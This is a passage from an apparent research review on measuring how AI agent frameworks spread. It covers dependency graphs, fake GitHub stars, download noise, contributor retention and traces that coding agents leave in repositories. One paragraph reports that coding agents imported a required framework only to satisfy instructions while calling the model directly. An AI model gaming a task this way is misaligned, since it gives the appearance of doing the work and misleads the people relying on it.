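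Arafat concludes that Java has the worst problem, not JavaScript as most people assume, but the comparison is not clear-cut because Arafat counted npm and Maven dependencies differently. The npm count included tools that only a package's own developers need, which raises the number of direct dependencies and lowers the ratio. The Maven count covered only what a project needs to compile and run. The total numbers of dependencies are nearly level, at 80 for the average Maven project and 84 for npm. The low figure for PyPI matters more here because many agent frameworks are Python packages. It suggests that counting only direct dependents misses less in Python than in JavaScript, although 50 popular packages are a small sample.

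The registries are also much larger than they were at the time of the early studies. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (Mens and Decan, 2024) reports that npm grew from 462,000 packages in April 2017 to 4.9 million in October 2024, and that Rust's registry grew 18-fold.

Reach indicates how much damage an attack could do, but it isn't a good predictor of where an attack will happen, because attackers also care about how easy it is to get in. In the event-stream attack, someone persuaded the maintainer of an npm package to hand over publishing rights, then added malicious code. According to a blog summary of the Zimmermann study, *Small world with high risks* (2019), event-stream would not have made the top 1,000 in a ranked list of targets, so an alarm that covered only those 1,000 packages would have missed the attack.

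### Agent frameworks in the graph

*ADK Arena*, by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), studies how well agents built with each of 51 Python agent frameworks perform. In an appendix, they applied the method to these frameworks. They read the files in which each framework declares its requirements and searched the source code for import statements, the lines that load another package, ignoring those in tests and examples.

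They found 54 links from one framework to another. In 6 of them, the first framework both declared and imported the second. In 8, it declared the second without importing it, perhaps as a leftover from an earlier version. In the remaining 40 (74 percent), it imported the second without declaring it.

A graph built from declared requirements alone would contain only 6 of the 46 links that exist in the code, a recall of 13 percent. It would also contain the 8 links that the code does not use, so its precision would be 6/14, or 43 percent. Ten other frameworks link to LlamaIndex, a framework for connecting models to documents, but none of those links is declared, so the registry's records would show no dependents for it among the 51.

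The undeclared links are probably less serious than Huang and colleagues suggest. Their paper describes the links as hidden fragility because a user who installs only the declared packages gets an error when the program reaches the import. But three frameworks that connect to many others, Agno, Composio and PraisonAI, account for 16 of the 54 links. Many of their imports are presumably adapters, which run only if the user has already installed the other framework and wants to combine the two. An adapter is still useful evidence of spread, since few people would write one for a framework they thought nobody used.

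LangChain is the hub of this graph. Fourteen of the other frameworks link to it, and five of them both declare and import it. Eighteen of the 51 frameworks have no links to any other.

Thirty-eight of the 51 frameworks require pydantic, a library that checks whether data has the right format, making it their most common dependency outside the group. Programs unrelated to AI also use pydantic, so it doesn't help in finding agents. A quarter of the requirements the frameworks declare set no limit on the version, so a faulty or malicious release of a popular library could spread quickly.

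### Counting the projects that build on a framework

The links between frameworks are weak evidence of how many people build agents with them, so in April 2026 Huang and colleagues collected two other numbers for each framework. The first is GitHub's own count of the public repositories that depend on it. The second is the number of hits from a GitHub search for the framework's name in requirements.txt and pyproject.toml, two files in which Python projects list their dependencies.

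| Framework | Dependent repositories | Code-search hits |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 279,700 | 32,000 |
| LangGraph | 38,500 | 15,200 |
| PydanticAI | 3,900 | 4,600 |
| Semantic Kernel | 2,600 | 1,900 |
| MetaGPT | 122 | 150 |
| Google ADK | no figure | 4,900 |

Google's framework ranks sixth of the 51 by code-search hits, but GitHub gives no count of its dependents. The paper's text reports this as zero dependents, while its table marks the figure as not available. A monitoring program that stored the missing figure as zero would put one of the most widely used frameworks at the bottom of the list.

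Code-search hits don't give a reliable estimate of the missing number, because the ratio between the two counts varies too much between frameworks. Google's framework would have about 4,200 dependent repositories with PydanticAI's ratio and about 43,000 with LangChain's.

Huang and colleagues blame a delay in GitHub's indexing and consider the count unreliable for frameworks less than a year old. Those frameworks matter most for an early warning. Delay may not be the whole explanation, though, because Wang and colleagues' December 2025 study of agent developers had no figure for Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, which was by then more than two years old.

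Wang and colleagues started instead from the projects that might use a framework. They collected 1,575 GitHub repositories whose name or description contained "agent" together with "AI", "LLM" or "assistant". Each had more than 10 stars and at least 5 forks. They then counted the frameworks in the topic tags that developers give their own projects, and checked the tags against declared requirements.

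MetaGPT, which imitates a software company with a team of agents, had 48,700 stars but appeared in only two of the repositories. (A table in the same paper gives 59,200 stars, probably from a later date.) LangGraph had 9,600 stars in the same early count and appeared in 26. Wang and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT is mainly a demonstration, and its 122 dependent repositories in April 2026 also suggest that few people build on it. But neither number measures how many people run it, because someone who downloads MetaGPT or any other harness and gives it a task is not counted as a dependent.

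LangChain, the most common framework in the sample, appears in 105 of the 1,575 repositories, or 7 percent, but many developers may not have tagged it. The check on declared requirements covered requirements.txt and package.json, so it would have missed Python projects that use only pyproject.toml.

One of the paper's main findings also does not fit its own table. Wang and colleagues report that 96 percent of the most-starred quarter of their projects combine two or more agent-related frameworks, which would be about 378 projects and at least 756 uses of a framework. But the table lists only 199 uses of the ten leading frameworks in the entire sample. The 96 percent figure either includes many frameworks outside the top ten or rests on looser evidence than the table.

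### What each count misses

Undeclared imports are probably the largest gap. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined 52 public repositories for language models and found that only 30 had a file of declared requirements. A count based on such files would miss the other 22. The researchers also read the import statements and found an average of 39 packages per repository, compared with 12 entries in the average requirements file. Some of that difference is harmless, because the 39 include parts of Python itself, which don't need to be declared. These repositories were for models, not agents, but research code for agents may well be just as untidy.

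Python dependencies are also difficult to trace because a package can determine its requirements during installation, depending on the user's machine, so they are not always listed in a file that a researcher can read in advance. Decan and colleagues left PyPI out of their study partly for this reason.

Copied code leaves even less evidence, because a developer who pastes a framework's folder into a new project doesn't need to declare it as a dependency. If the copy keeps the original name, an import search may find it, but if the developer renames it, only a comparison of the code will. Anyone who wanted to hide a connection to a notorious tool would probably copy and rename it. Open forks also divide the count. AG2 split off from Microsoft's AutoGen, and the two now have separate totals (774 dependent repositories for AG2 and 4,100 for AutoGen), so neither number measures how far the shared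 code has spread.

Other errors make the counts too high. Developers often leave a requirement in the file after they have stopped using the package. Some packages also seem to exist only to depend on as many others as possible. Decan and colleagues found about 250 of these on npm after the left-pad incident and removed them from the data. Someone who wanted a framework to look popular could publish similar packages for very little money.

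Coding agents add a newer kind of false dependent. When Huang and colleagues had coding agents write a program with each framework, the agents often imported the framework to satisfy the instructions but called the model directly to do the work, so the team had to write a check that rejects these programs. As agents write more of the code on GitHub, an import will become weaker evidence that anyone uses the framework.

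### Combining the counts

Because the counts fail in different ways, it helps to collect several, but adding them together would count some repositories more than once. Suppose GitHub's index lists 120 repositories that depend on agentkit, a code search finds 300, and 80 are on both lists. The lists then contain 340 different repositories, not 420. The capture-recapture formula gives a rough estimate of 120 × 300 ÷ 80 = 450 declared dependents in total, so perhaps 110 are on neither list. As with the lists of MCP servers, this estimate is probably too low. The calculation also requires the names of the repositories, so it can't be done for Google's framework from Huang and colleagues' table, which gives only totals.

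A search for imports would then add projects that use agentkit without declaring it. A careful monitor would count these separately, because some will be adapters that never run. Projects that both declare and import agentkit are the strongest evidence, and a sample of them is worth reading to check whether the code calls the framework. Searching for near-identical code, much as Wu's team did to find duplicate servers, could identify renamed copies, although doing so across GitHub would take a lot of computing. Where a source has no figure, the monitor should record a blank and rely on the other sources.

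The method also has to stay the same from month to month. If a monitor starts searching pyproject.toml in June, every framework will seem to spread suddenly that month. Kikas and colleagues kept every project in their monthly graphs once it had appeared. That is fine for studying growth, but it means the count can't fall when developers abandon a framework.

Totals are a poor basis for an alarm because the old frameworks dominate them. LangChain had about 272,000 dependent repositories in the table that Wang and colleagues compiled in the second half of 2025 and 279,700 in the April 2026 table, a rise of 3 percent. Over the same period, LangGraph's count rose by 15 percent, and that of Camel, a research framework for simulating groups of agents, more than doubled, from 163 to 380.

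An alarm set to go off at 10,000 new dependents would not have gone off for any of the three frameworks. One set to go off when a framework's dependents double would have flagged Camel, based on 217 repositories that could all have come from a single university course. One person could open all 217 and see what they do.

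## Reading stars, downloads and contributor counts

Dependents show little about agents that people run unmodified, so a monitor has to judge those agents mainly by their stars, downloads and contributor counts. Each count records a different event, and all three are easy to misread or fake.

### Stars and the market for fake ones

Stars are usually the earliest of the three signals because people can star a project as soon as they hear of it, but they are also very cheap to fake. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of €0.08 for a star from an account that GitHub will probably remove within a month, and €0.80 for one from a more convincing account. (FOSS means free and open-source software.) At those prices, a thousand stars cost between €80 and €800.

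He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched for bought stars across the whole site. Their program, StarScout, went through a public archive of GitHub activity with 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. It looks for two patterns:

- Low activity: an account gives a single star, does at most one other thing in the same repository that day, and leaves no other trace.
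- Lockstep: a group of at least 50 accounts stars at least 10 repositories, and each repository gets stars from at least 25 of those accounts within 30 days. A seller who reuses accounts and promises quick delivery can hardly avoid this.

StarScout found about 1.06 million stars with the first pattern and 4.93 million with the second, in 26,254 repositories. But sellers' accounts also star well-known projects to look normal, so a project can have fake stars that its owner never bought. He and colleagues therefore kept only repositories where suspected fake stars made up more than 10 percent of all stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and exceeded half of new stars. This left 18,617 repositories and 3.81 million stars.

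The researchers tested StarScout on a known malware campaign with 847 starred repositories, and it found 81 percent of them. They could not check directly how many of the suspected stars were fake, so they looked at how many of the 18,617 repositories had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025. Ninety percent had, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. Many of the deleted ones had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

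The deletion rate is good evidence that StarScout finds short-lived scams, but weaker evidence about the projects that survived, which are the most likely to include real agents. When He and colleagues sorted a sample of those projects by hand, AI projects made up 17 percent, the largest group after spam and phishing.

Fake stars make up a small share of all stars, but they are a large problem for anyone who uses stars to find new projects. In July 2024, about 17 percent of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had suspected fake-star campaigns.

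Fake stars seem to mislead people who count stars more than people who install software. He et al. found that a 1 percent increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07 percent increase in real stars the next month, about a fifth of the effect of an equal increase in real stars. After two months, the association turned negative.

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether adding stars to a package increases its use. They picked 100 of 622 new Python packages at random, asked acquaintances to star them, and bought another 50 stars each for 25 of them. They detected no increase in downloads, forks or pull requests over the following months. With only 25 packages in the group with bought stars, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and it provides little evidence about larger campaigns. It also leaves open whether coding agents, which often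 choose packages with little human checking, are easier to fool.

### Why a flagged star may be real

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, applied a simpler test to 808,042 stars on 15 agent frameworks, from late 2022 to March 2026. The test checks three things about each star:

1. The account was no more than 7 days old.
2. The account's profile was empty, with no name, biography, location, email or website.
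3. The project received at least 50 stars in the same clock hour.

A star that meets two or more of these conditions gets a flag. The table shows the three projects with the highest share of flagged stars. Langflow is a visual tool for building agents, and AutoGPT was one of the first programs to let a language model pursue a goal by itself.

| Project | All stars | New account | Empty profile | Busy hour | Flagged |
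|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | 146,655 | 39,944 | 82,335 | 2,817 | 40,547 (27.7%) |
| AutoGPT | 182,405 | 4,655 | 50,399 | 110,803 | 30,655 (16.8%) |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 19,699 | 257 | 4,979 | 4,624 | 1,154 (5.9%) |

The flags on AutoGPT's stars are poor evidence of manipulation. The project gained 111,967 stars in April 2023, an average of 156 an hour, three times the threshold for a busy hour. Nearly every star that month therefore met the busy-hour condition, and an empty profile was enough to get it flagged.

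Empty profiles are common among ordinary users. If AutoGPT's were spread evenly over busy and quiet hours, about 30,600 stars would have both an empty profile and a busy hour (50,399 × 110,803 ÷ 182,405). The test flagged 30,655 stars in all. Accounts with empty profiles were therefore no more common during the rush than outside it, although a campaign run with throwaway accounts should have made them more common. (The paper reports that 60.7 percent of the flagged stars came in busy periods, but that figure is the share of all AutoGPT's stars.)

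Langflow's flags are harder to explain. More than a quarter of its stars came from accounts no more than a week old, compared with under 3 percent for AutoGPT, and nearly all of those new accounts had empty profiles. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IBM's purchase of Langflow's parent company may have drawn unusual attention, but they do not rule out a coordinated campaign. Langflow may also attract people who do little programming and join GitHub just to get it. GitHub could probably settle the matter with private data such as IP addresses, which outside researchers do not have.

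The test can also miss purchased stars. Shen and Sood bought theirs from accounts that were about three weeks old, and the seller spread the delivery over a few days. Each star would have met at most one condition, so the test would have flagged none of them. StarScout is more likely to catch such stars because it compares what the same accounts do across many repositories.

Neither test is reliable for individual stars, so the safest approach is to calculate a project's growth with and without the suspected ones and see whether the conclusion changes. The monitor also needs to save the numbers every day, because GitHub's list of stars omits those that users or GitHub have since removed.

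### AutoGPT's surge and what followed

AutoGPT was released in March 2023. It gained 111,967 stars in April, 61 percent of the total it had three years later. Demonstrations on social media had seemed to show it doing research, writing code and planning trips without help. In practice, it tended to get stuck in loops and use up the credit its users had bought to access the model. Its growth fell sharply within a few months.

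Contributor counts give some idea of how much lasting interest there was. A contributor is someone who has written a commit or pull request for the project, which takes far more effort than a star. Zhang and colleagues compare the two:

contributors per 1,000 stars = contributors ÷ stars × 1,000

AutoGPT has 1,716 contributors and 182,405 stars, or 9.4 contributors per 1,000 stars. (The paper's abstract gives the ratio as fewer than 9, but its table gives 9.4.) LangChain has 5,362 contributors and about 130,000 stars, or 41.2 per 1,000. MetaGPT has the lowest ratio of the 15 projects, at 3.9.

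The ratio can be unfair to famous projects. AutoGPT has more contributors than any of the other frameworks except LangChain, but its ratio is low, mostly because so many people looked at the project and starred it in April 2023. Without that month's stars, its ratio would be 24.4, slightly above LangGraph's 23.1. Langflow's ratio is 4.8, and removing every flagged star would raise it only to 6.7, so suspicious stars do not explain why it has so few contributors relative to its stars.

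Retention is more informative. Zhang and colleagues took the people who first contributed to a project within 180 days of its creation and counted how many contributed again. Of AutoGPT's 431 early contributors, around 30 percent had returned within 30 days and fewer than 35 percent within a year. About 45 percent of LangChain's 569 early contributors returned. For most projects, the figure hardly changed after 90 days, so a monitor can get most of the information retention provides within three months, and a good part of it within one.

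High retention can have more than one cause, though. Two Microsoft projects, Agent Framework and Semantic Kernel, had the highest rates, at 69 and 68 percent. But 58 percent of Agent Framework's early contributors and 42 percent of Semantic Kernel's had visible ties to Microsoft, so many of them presumably came back because the work was part of their job.

Contributor counts also need cleaning, because they include automated accounts that update dependencies and close old reports. Zhang and colleagues removed those whose names matched patterns such as "bot" or "dependabot", but this misses automated accounts with ordinary names. Commit histories are less reliable than contributor counts. GitHub displays a project's history as the maintainer uploaded it, and Swierzy and colleagues point out that a maintainer can invent years of activity. Inventing contributors is harder because each needs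 a separate account.

Even an accurate count of contributors doesn't show how much each one contributes. In *Agentic AI Momentum Report*, Boysel (2026) examined 116 open-source agent projects for the Linux Foundation and classed LangChain as effectively controlled by one organisation, which accounts for more than half of all contributions. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that only 1.2 percent of LangChain's early contributors had visible ties to the company behind it. Both findings can be true if thousands of outsiders each contribute a little and a small staff makes most of the contributions. Boysel measures this concentration by counting the fewest organisations or people who together account for half of a project's contributions. If that number is one, the project may stall when a single company loses interest, however many contributors the project has.

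### What a download counts

Download counts include downloads by both people and machines, and which machines account for the most depends on the package. For popular packages, build servers are probably the largest source. Suppose five developers use agentkit, the invented framework from the previous section, and each installs it once, for a total of 5 downloads. Their build server tests every proposed change on a clean machine and installs agentkit each time. At 40 tests a day, it adds 1,200 downloads in a 30-day month. If the team then sets up a cache, which keeps a local copy of the file, the 1,200 could drop to almost nothing even though the five developers use agentkit as much as before.

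Mirrors and security scanners account for a larger share of downloads for obscure packages, because they download even packages that no developer has heard of. The scanners fetch each new package to look for malicious code.

*SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate from npm's creators that a package can get up to 50 downloads a day without any developer installing it. In February 2020, about 94 percent of npm packages and 93 percent of PyPI packages had fewer than 350 downloads a week, the equivalent weekly figure. The paper applies the npm estimate to PyPI without a separate check.

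There is more direct evidence for PyPI. Shen and Sood used the installer names in PyPI's download log to exclude known bots such as Bandersnatch, its official mirroring program. With those bots excluded, the median new package in their sample had 86 downloads about eight weeks after it appeared and about 164 after six months. That is roughly 11 a week for the first eight weeks and 4 or 5 a week after that.

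It would be a mistake to read even these as people. The filter labels pip, the standard installer for Python, as human, but build servers use pip as well. A second experiment by Shen and Sood shows how little the label means. They wrote a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times, and the median "human" count of those packages rose by 83 compared with the rest. (The extra downloads did not attract any more afterwards.)

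Cleaning a download count therefore means excluding the known mirrors, where the registry's log allows it, and then subtracting the background. *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (2020) notes that bot downloads on npm are fairly stable and vary only with time, so researchers can remove their effect by controlling for the date. A monitor could take a few hundred packages of the same age that nobody seems to use and find their median downloads for the week. If agentkit has 900 downloads that week and the unused packages have a median of 300, the excess is 600.

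The excess still includes downloads by build servers, which are evidence that somebody is using the package but not of how many people are. Frequent releases can also raise the count, since mirrors and scanners fetch each new version.

### Why stars and downloads disagree

In April 2026, Huang and colleagues recorded the stars and monthly PyPI downloads of the 51 Python frameworks they studied. They report that five packages account for over 93 percent of downloads, but the figures in their table add up to about 91.5 percent. LangChain alone had 233.1 million, more than the next four combined. These are shares of downloads, not users, because installing a single agent may download several of the packages.

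MetaGPT had 67,500 stars and 42,000 monthly downloads, or 0.6 downloads per star. Anthropic's package had 3,300 stars and 103.8 million monthly downloads, or about 31,000 per star. Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers copy MetaGPT from its repository for experiments and rarely install it as a package. MetaGPT still averages about 1,400 downloads a day, far above the npm estimate of background downloads, so somebody is probably using the package.

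Anthropic's package gets many of its downloads because other packages depend on it. The paper calls it both the "Anthropic SDK" and the "Anthropic Agent SDK". Given the high download count, it is probably the company's general library for calling its models, in which case many of the programs that download it are not agents.

Twelve frameworks appear in both this study and the one by Zhang and colleagues, so we can check which signal agrees best with downloads. The star and contributor counts below are from March 2026, and the download counts are from April.

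| Framework | Monthly downloads | Stars | Contributors | Contributors per 1,000 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 233.1 million | 130,000 | 5,362 | 41.2 |
| LangGraph | 44.9 million | 26,295 | 607 | 23.1 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 24.2 million | 19,699 | 438 | 22.2 |
| PydanticAI | 23.4 million | 15,950 | 675 | 42.3 |
| CrewAI | 6.7 million | 46,105 | 645 | 14.0 |
| Google ADK | 6.4 million | 18,460 | 621 | 33.6 |
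| Semantic Kernel | 2.7 million | 27,437 | 618 | 22.5 |
| AutoGen | 1.4 million | 55,842 | 869 | 15.6 |
| smolagents | 559,400 | 25,940 | 395 | 15.2 |
| Agent Framework | 436,700 | 7,872 | 204 | 25.9 |
| AgentScope | 217,900 | 18,027 | 145 | 8.0 |
| MetaGPT | 42,000 | 65,424 | 257 | 3.9 |

Rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from 1 for the same order, through 0 for no relation, to −1 for the reverse order. Downloads have a rank correlation of 0.17 with stars, 0.63 with contributors per 1,000 stars, and 0.66 with the number of contributors. In this sample, the number of contributors is a much better guide to downloads than stars are, and dividing it by stars doesn't improve it. Twelve frameworks are too few to be sure of this, and downloads are an imperfect measure of use.

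### Reading the signals together

A monitor that follows a new agent project could combine the signals like this:

1. Save the stars, downloads and contributors every day from the project's first appearance, because some of the history will not be available later.
2. Clean each signal as described above, and keep the raw numbers as well. A large gap between the two is a reason to look closer.
3. Compare the project with others of the same age in the same week, so that registry-wide changes don't look like growth.
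4. Look for signals that contradict each other. Swierzy and colleagues did this with a scheme that promised to reward developers according to how much other software depended on theirs. Many of its top-ranked projects had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week. The researchers traced 71,710 spam packages on npm to the scheme, and 532 of npm's 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents were among them.
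5. When stars jump, check again after 30 and 90 days to see whether downloads have stayed up, whether early contributors have returned, and whether other projects have begun to depend on the software.
6. Read the code and a sample of the projects that use it before drawing any conclusion about what people do with it.

The fifth step separates a passing surge from lasting use. In a passing surge, the star count jumps and then nearly stops growing, downloads sink back towards the background level, and most early contributors never return. With lasting use, downloads hold up after star growth slows, and contributors keep changing the code because their own work depends on it. AutoGPT's stars and contributor retention fit the pattern of a passing surge, while LangChain shows lasting use. LangChain grew from 30,848 stars after six months to 118,477 after three years, gaining about 2,900 a month.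 It also had more early contributors than AutoGPT and kept a larger share of them.

The download part of this pattern is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues did not collect download histories. They also chose frameworks that were still prominent in 2026. Nobody has tested the pattern on failed projects, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

Waiting for the 30-day or 90-day check to confirm a surge also uses up one or three months of lead time, and people can do harm with a tool sooner than that, even if the surge passes. AutoGPT reached more than 100,000 people in one month. A criminal among them would have needed it to work only once and would have had no reason to return as a contributor. If the institute from the first section saw a similar surge in a tool for sending bulk text messages, it should read and test the code that week, then use the later checks to decide how long to keep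 watching.

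## Detecting agents at work from the traces they leave

Stars, downloads and contributors are evidence of interest in an agent, but they don't prove that anyone has run it. The traces that coding agents leave in repositories are better evidence of use, and they also reveal the many projects that use agents but aren't about AI.

### The kinds of trace

Suppose Jonas has a coding agent fix another bug in datefix and sends the result to Mara. Depending on the agent and its settings, he may leave several traces in public:

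- Files: he may add a file that configures the agent or instructs it in ordinary language. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and many agents read AGENTS.md.
- Commit signatures: many agents add a line such as "Co-authored-by: Claude" to the commit message.
- Accounts: GitHub's Copilot and the commercial agent Devin open pull requests from their own accounts. OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of whoever started them, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026).
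- Branch names: a branch is a separate line of work within a repository. Codex starts the names of its branches with "codex/" unless the user changes the setting.
- Pull-request text and labels: the agent may write the description, add a line that names itself, or attach a label.

A file shows that somebody set up an agent, but not whether they kept using it. If a commit has an agent's signature, the agent took part in it, but the signature doesn't show how much of the work the agent did.

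### Writing a rule and checking it

To search for a trace, a researcher needs a rule that a program can apply. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Java projects, identified Copilot's work by looking for branch names that start with "copilot/", pull requests that Copilot's account wrote or was assigned to, and commits with Copilot as the author. Using these rules and similar ones for four other agents, it found 22,932 Java repositories with at least one likely agent contribution.

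Robbes and colleagues wrote 196 rules for detecting 63 agents. For each agent, they read the documentation, inspected repositories that probably used it, noted the traces it had left, and searched GitHub for the same traces elsewhere. They dropped rules that produced too many false positives. For example, CONVENTIONS.md is the recommended instructions file for the open-source agent Aider, but many projects use that name for rules addressed to human programmers. They kept AGENTS.md as evidence that a project used some agent, although the file no longer identifies which one.

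Two people then checked about 400 matches of each type by hand. Leaving out matches that had since disappeared, they found no clear errors among 385 files, 8 among 397 commits and 1 among 398 pull requests. Another 15 files and 19 commits were borderline, mostly because the tool had reviewed code or made a small fix.

These error rates may be slightly too low. The researchers drew their samples from projects that had both agent files and agent commits, where a match is more likely to be genuine than in projects with only one kind of trace. The check also can't show how many agents the rules missed.

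Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and labelled 495 matches by hand. All the matches based on an agent's own account were correct, as were 92 percent of those based on configuration files. For commit signatures, 75 percent of matches were correct in the October 2025 copy of the archive and 90.5 percent in the April 2026 copy. Some of the errors came from mistaking human programmers named Claude for the agent.

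A rule can also be too strict. The researchers' first pattern for Replit, a commercial service that builds apps, matched 4 commits. When they also searched for a second line that Replit puts in its commit messages, the number rose to 312,705.

Even an accurate rule can miss nearly all of an agent's commits if it relies on the wrong trace. Using both signatures and author addresses, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 Claude Code commits in the October 2025 copy. Searching by author address alone would have found 28,154, or 3.3 percent.

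### Pull requests and commits show different agents

AIDev is the largest collection of agent pull requests. Its first version, in July 2025, had about 456,000. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a larger version, with 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories. That version ends on 1 August 2025, so it covers only the early months of these agents.

Khosravani and Mockus compared AIDev with their own count of commits, which runs a few months longer:

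| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the October 2025 archive |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex accounts for 87 percent of the pull requests but almost none of the commits. Much of its work is added to projects by squash merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one and can erase the agent's signature. Claude Code usually commits directly, and Robbes and colleagues note that opening pull requests only became part of its workflow in late September 2025, after the period AIDev covers.

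The few extra months do not explain the gap. Over the period AIDev covers, Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories, and AIDev missed 79 percent of them. Ranking agents by pull requests would have put the agent with the second most commits in last place.

### How many projects use coding agents

Robbes and colleagues combined files, commits and pull requests to estimate adoption. Their sample consists of GitHub projects with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code that had been active in the previous three months. In February 2026, 12.08 percent of the 128,018 projects had traces of agent files. Of the other 87.92 percent, 11.51 percent had agent commits. Adding the two groups gives the low estimate:

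12.08 + 87.92 × 0.1151 = 22.20 percent

The high estimate tries to include hidden use. Only 61.03 percent of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If the commit rules find the same share of agent users among projects without files, the second group is larger than it looks:

12.08 + (87.92 × 0.1151) ÷ 0.6103 = 28.66 percent

The 61 percent figure seems solid, since Khosravani and Mockus looked at 21,078 projects with Claude configuration files and found Claude commits in 63.6 percent of them. Treating the remaining 39 percent as hidden users is doubtful, because some probably tried an agent once and gave up. But people who keep their agent files private may also be unusually likely to turn off signatures, so even the high estimate could be too low.

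The first version of the study, with data from the end of October 2025, put adoption between 15.85 and 22.60 percent. The low estimate then rose by more than 6 percentage points in under four months. A change in method may explain part of the rise, because the first version checked commits in only a sample of the projects without agent files.

The February figure probably understates adoption among active projects, because the researchers fixed their list of projects in August 2025 and so missed newer ones, which use agents the most. Agent files turned up in 26 percent of the youngest tenth of the sample, compared with 8 percent of the oldest tenth.

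Other studies give very different numbers. A scan of 217,000 repositories in October 2025 looked only at configuration files and found agents in 4.9 percent. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) looked only for AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, and found at least one of them in 26.3 percent of popular projects. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida, 2026) examined projects that already had agent pull requests and found that most had very few.

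| Study | End of data | Projects covered | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raida | July 2025 | 2,361 with agent pull requests and at least 100 stars | Pull requests | Median of 1 or 2 in three months |
| Robbes and colleagues, first version | October 2025 | 129,134 with at least 10 stars | Files, commits, pull requests | 15.85–22.60% |
| Robbes and colleagues, latest version | February 2026 | 128,018 with at least 10 stars | Files, commits, pull requests | 22.20–28.66% |
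| Khosravani and Mockus | April 2026 | More than 180 million | Commits | 315,426 projects |
| Zarzycki | October 2026 | 22,854 with at least 1,000 stars | Two files | 26.3% |

The measured adoption rate depends most on which projects are counted. The 315,426 projects that Khosravani and Mockus found are only about 0.2 percent of their archive, but most of the archived projects are no longer worked on. Among popular projects, adoption rises with the number of stars. Zarzycki found agent instructions in 23.2 percent of the least-starred group and 59.6 percent of the 89 projects with the most stars.

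The estimates also depend on the date and the kind of trace. If Robbes and colleagues had relied on files alone, they would have reported 7.89 percent for the end of October 2025, which is half their low estimate. That is not far from the 4.9 percent in the larger scan. Zarzycki's figure is a year newer, so it can't be compared directly with either.

All these percentages count a project as an adopter after a single trace, so they do not measure how much work agents do. Raida's 2,361 repositories had 25,264 agent pull requests, an average of almost 11 each in three months, but the median was one or two. A few heavy users accounted for most of the activity. Every repository in the sample had at least one agent pull request, so the median for all popular projects at the time was presumably zero.

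Robbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in commits. In the median project with visible agent commits, agents had helped with 6.7 percent of all commits since adoption. About a quarter of the projects that had both agent files and agent commits used agents for more than a fifth of their commits. A rise in heavy use is probably more informative to anyone monitoring the spread of agents than another percentage point of adoption, because a project counts as an adopter after one experimental commit.

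### Recognising an agent without a label

If an agent leaves no signature, its style may still give it away. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a program to tell the five agents in AIDev apart using 41 features, such as the length of commit messages and the number of files changed. It reached an F1 score of 97.2 percent. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

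F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

That score measures how well the method tells the five agents apart when one of them certainly wrote the pull request. The method did much worse on Claude Code, the rarest agent in the data, identifying only 57 percent of its pull requests.

A monitor first needs to know whether an agent was involved. In a follow-up, *AgenTag* (2026), Ghaleb removed signatures, links and the agents' names, then tested whether a new program could still tell agent pull requests from human ones. It did so with an F1 of 0.89, or 0.85 using only the title and description. In a stricter test on repositories it had not seen in training, its F1 from the description was 0.81.

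The follow-up also finds that Codex writes the shortest commit messages, correcting the earlier paper, which described them as unusually detailed and multi-line. Message format helped the first program recognise Codex, but that didn't show whether Codex's messages were longer or shorter than other agents'. Signatures also distorted the measurements, since a co-author line turns a one-line message into a longer one.

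In Ghaleb's test, the program scored an F1 of 0.89 on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, but it could overestimate the agents' share where their pull requests are rare. Suppose agents wrote 50 of 1,000 pull requests and the program classified 89 percent of each kind correctly. It would flag about 45 agent pull requests and 105 human ones, putting the agents' share at 15 percent when the true share is 5 percent.

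There is a standard correction for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The corrected share here is (0.149 − 0.11) ÷ (0.89 − 0.11), or 5 percent. But this result depends heavily on the assumed error rates. With an assumed false-alarm rate of 8 percent instead of 11, the corrected share would be 8.5 percent.

The error rates are hard to measure because nobody has a sample of human work known to be free of agent work. Of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human, 334 (5 percent) carry explicit signs of an AI tool. Among the ones that Ghaleb's program rated most likely to be an agent's work, 39 percent carry such signs, even though the program had no access to them. Some of its apparent false alarms were therefore correct.

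Other classifiers use only the code itself. Many of them measure how easily a language model can predict each successive piece of the code, because machine-written code tends to be more predictable. Ghaleb cites one that distinguished ChatGPT's code from human code with 93 percent accuracy. Simone Daniotti and colleagues used a code classifier to study how AI-written Python had spread between countries. This approach can cover the years before agents began to sign their work, but it also counts code that someone pasted from a chatbot, so it doesn't isolate the work of agents.

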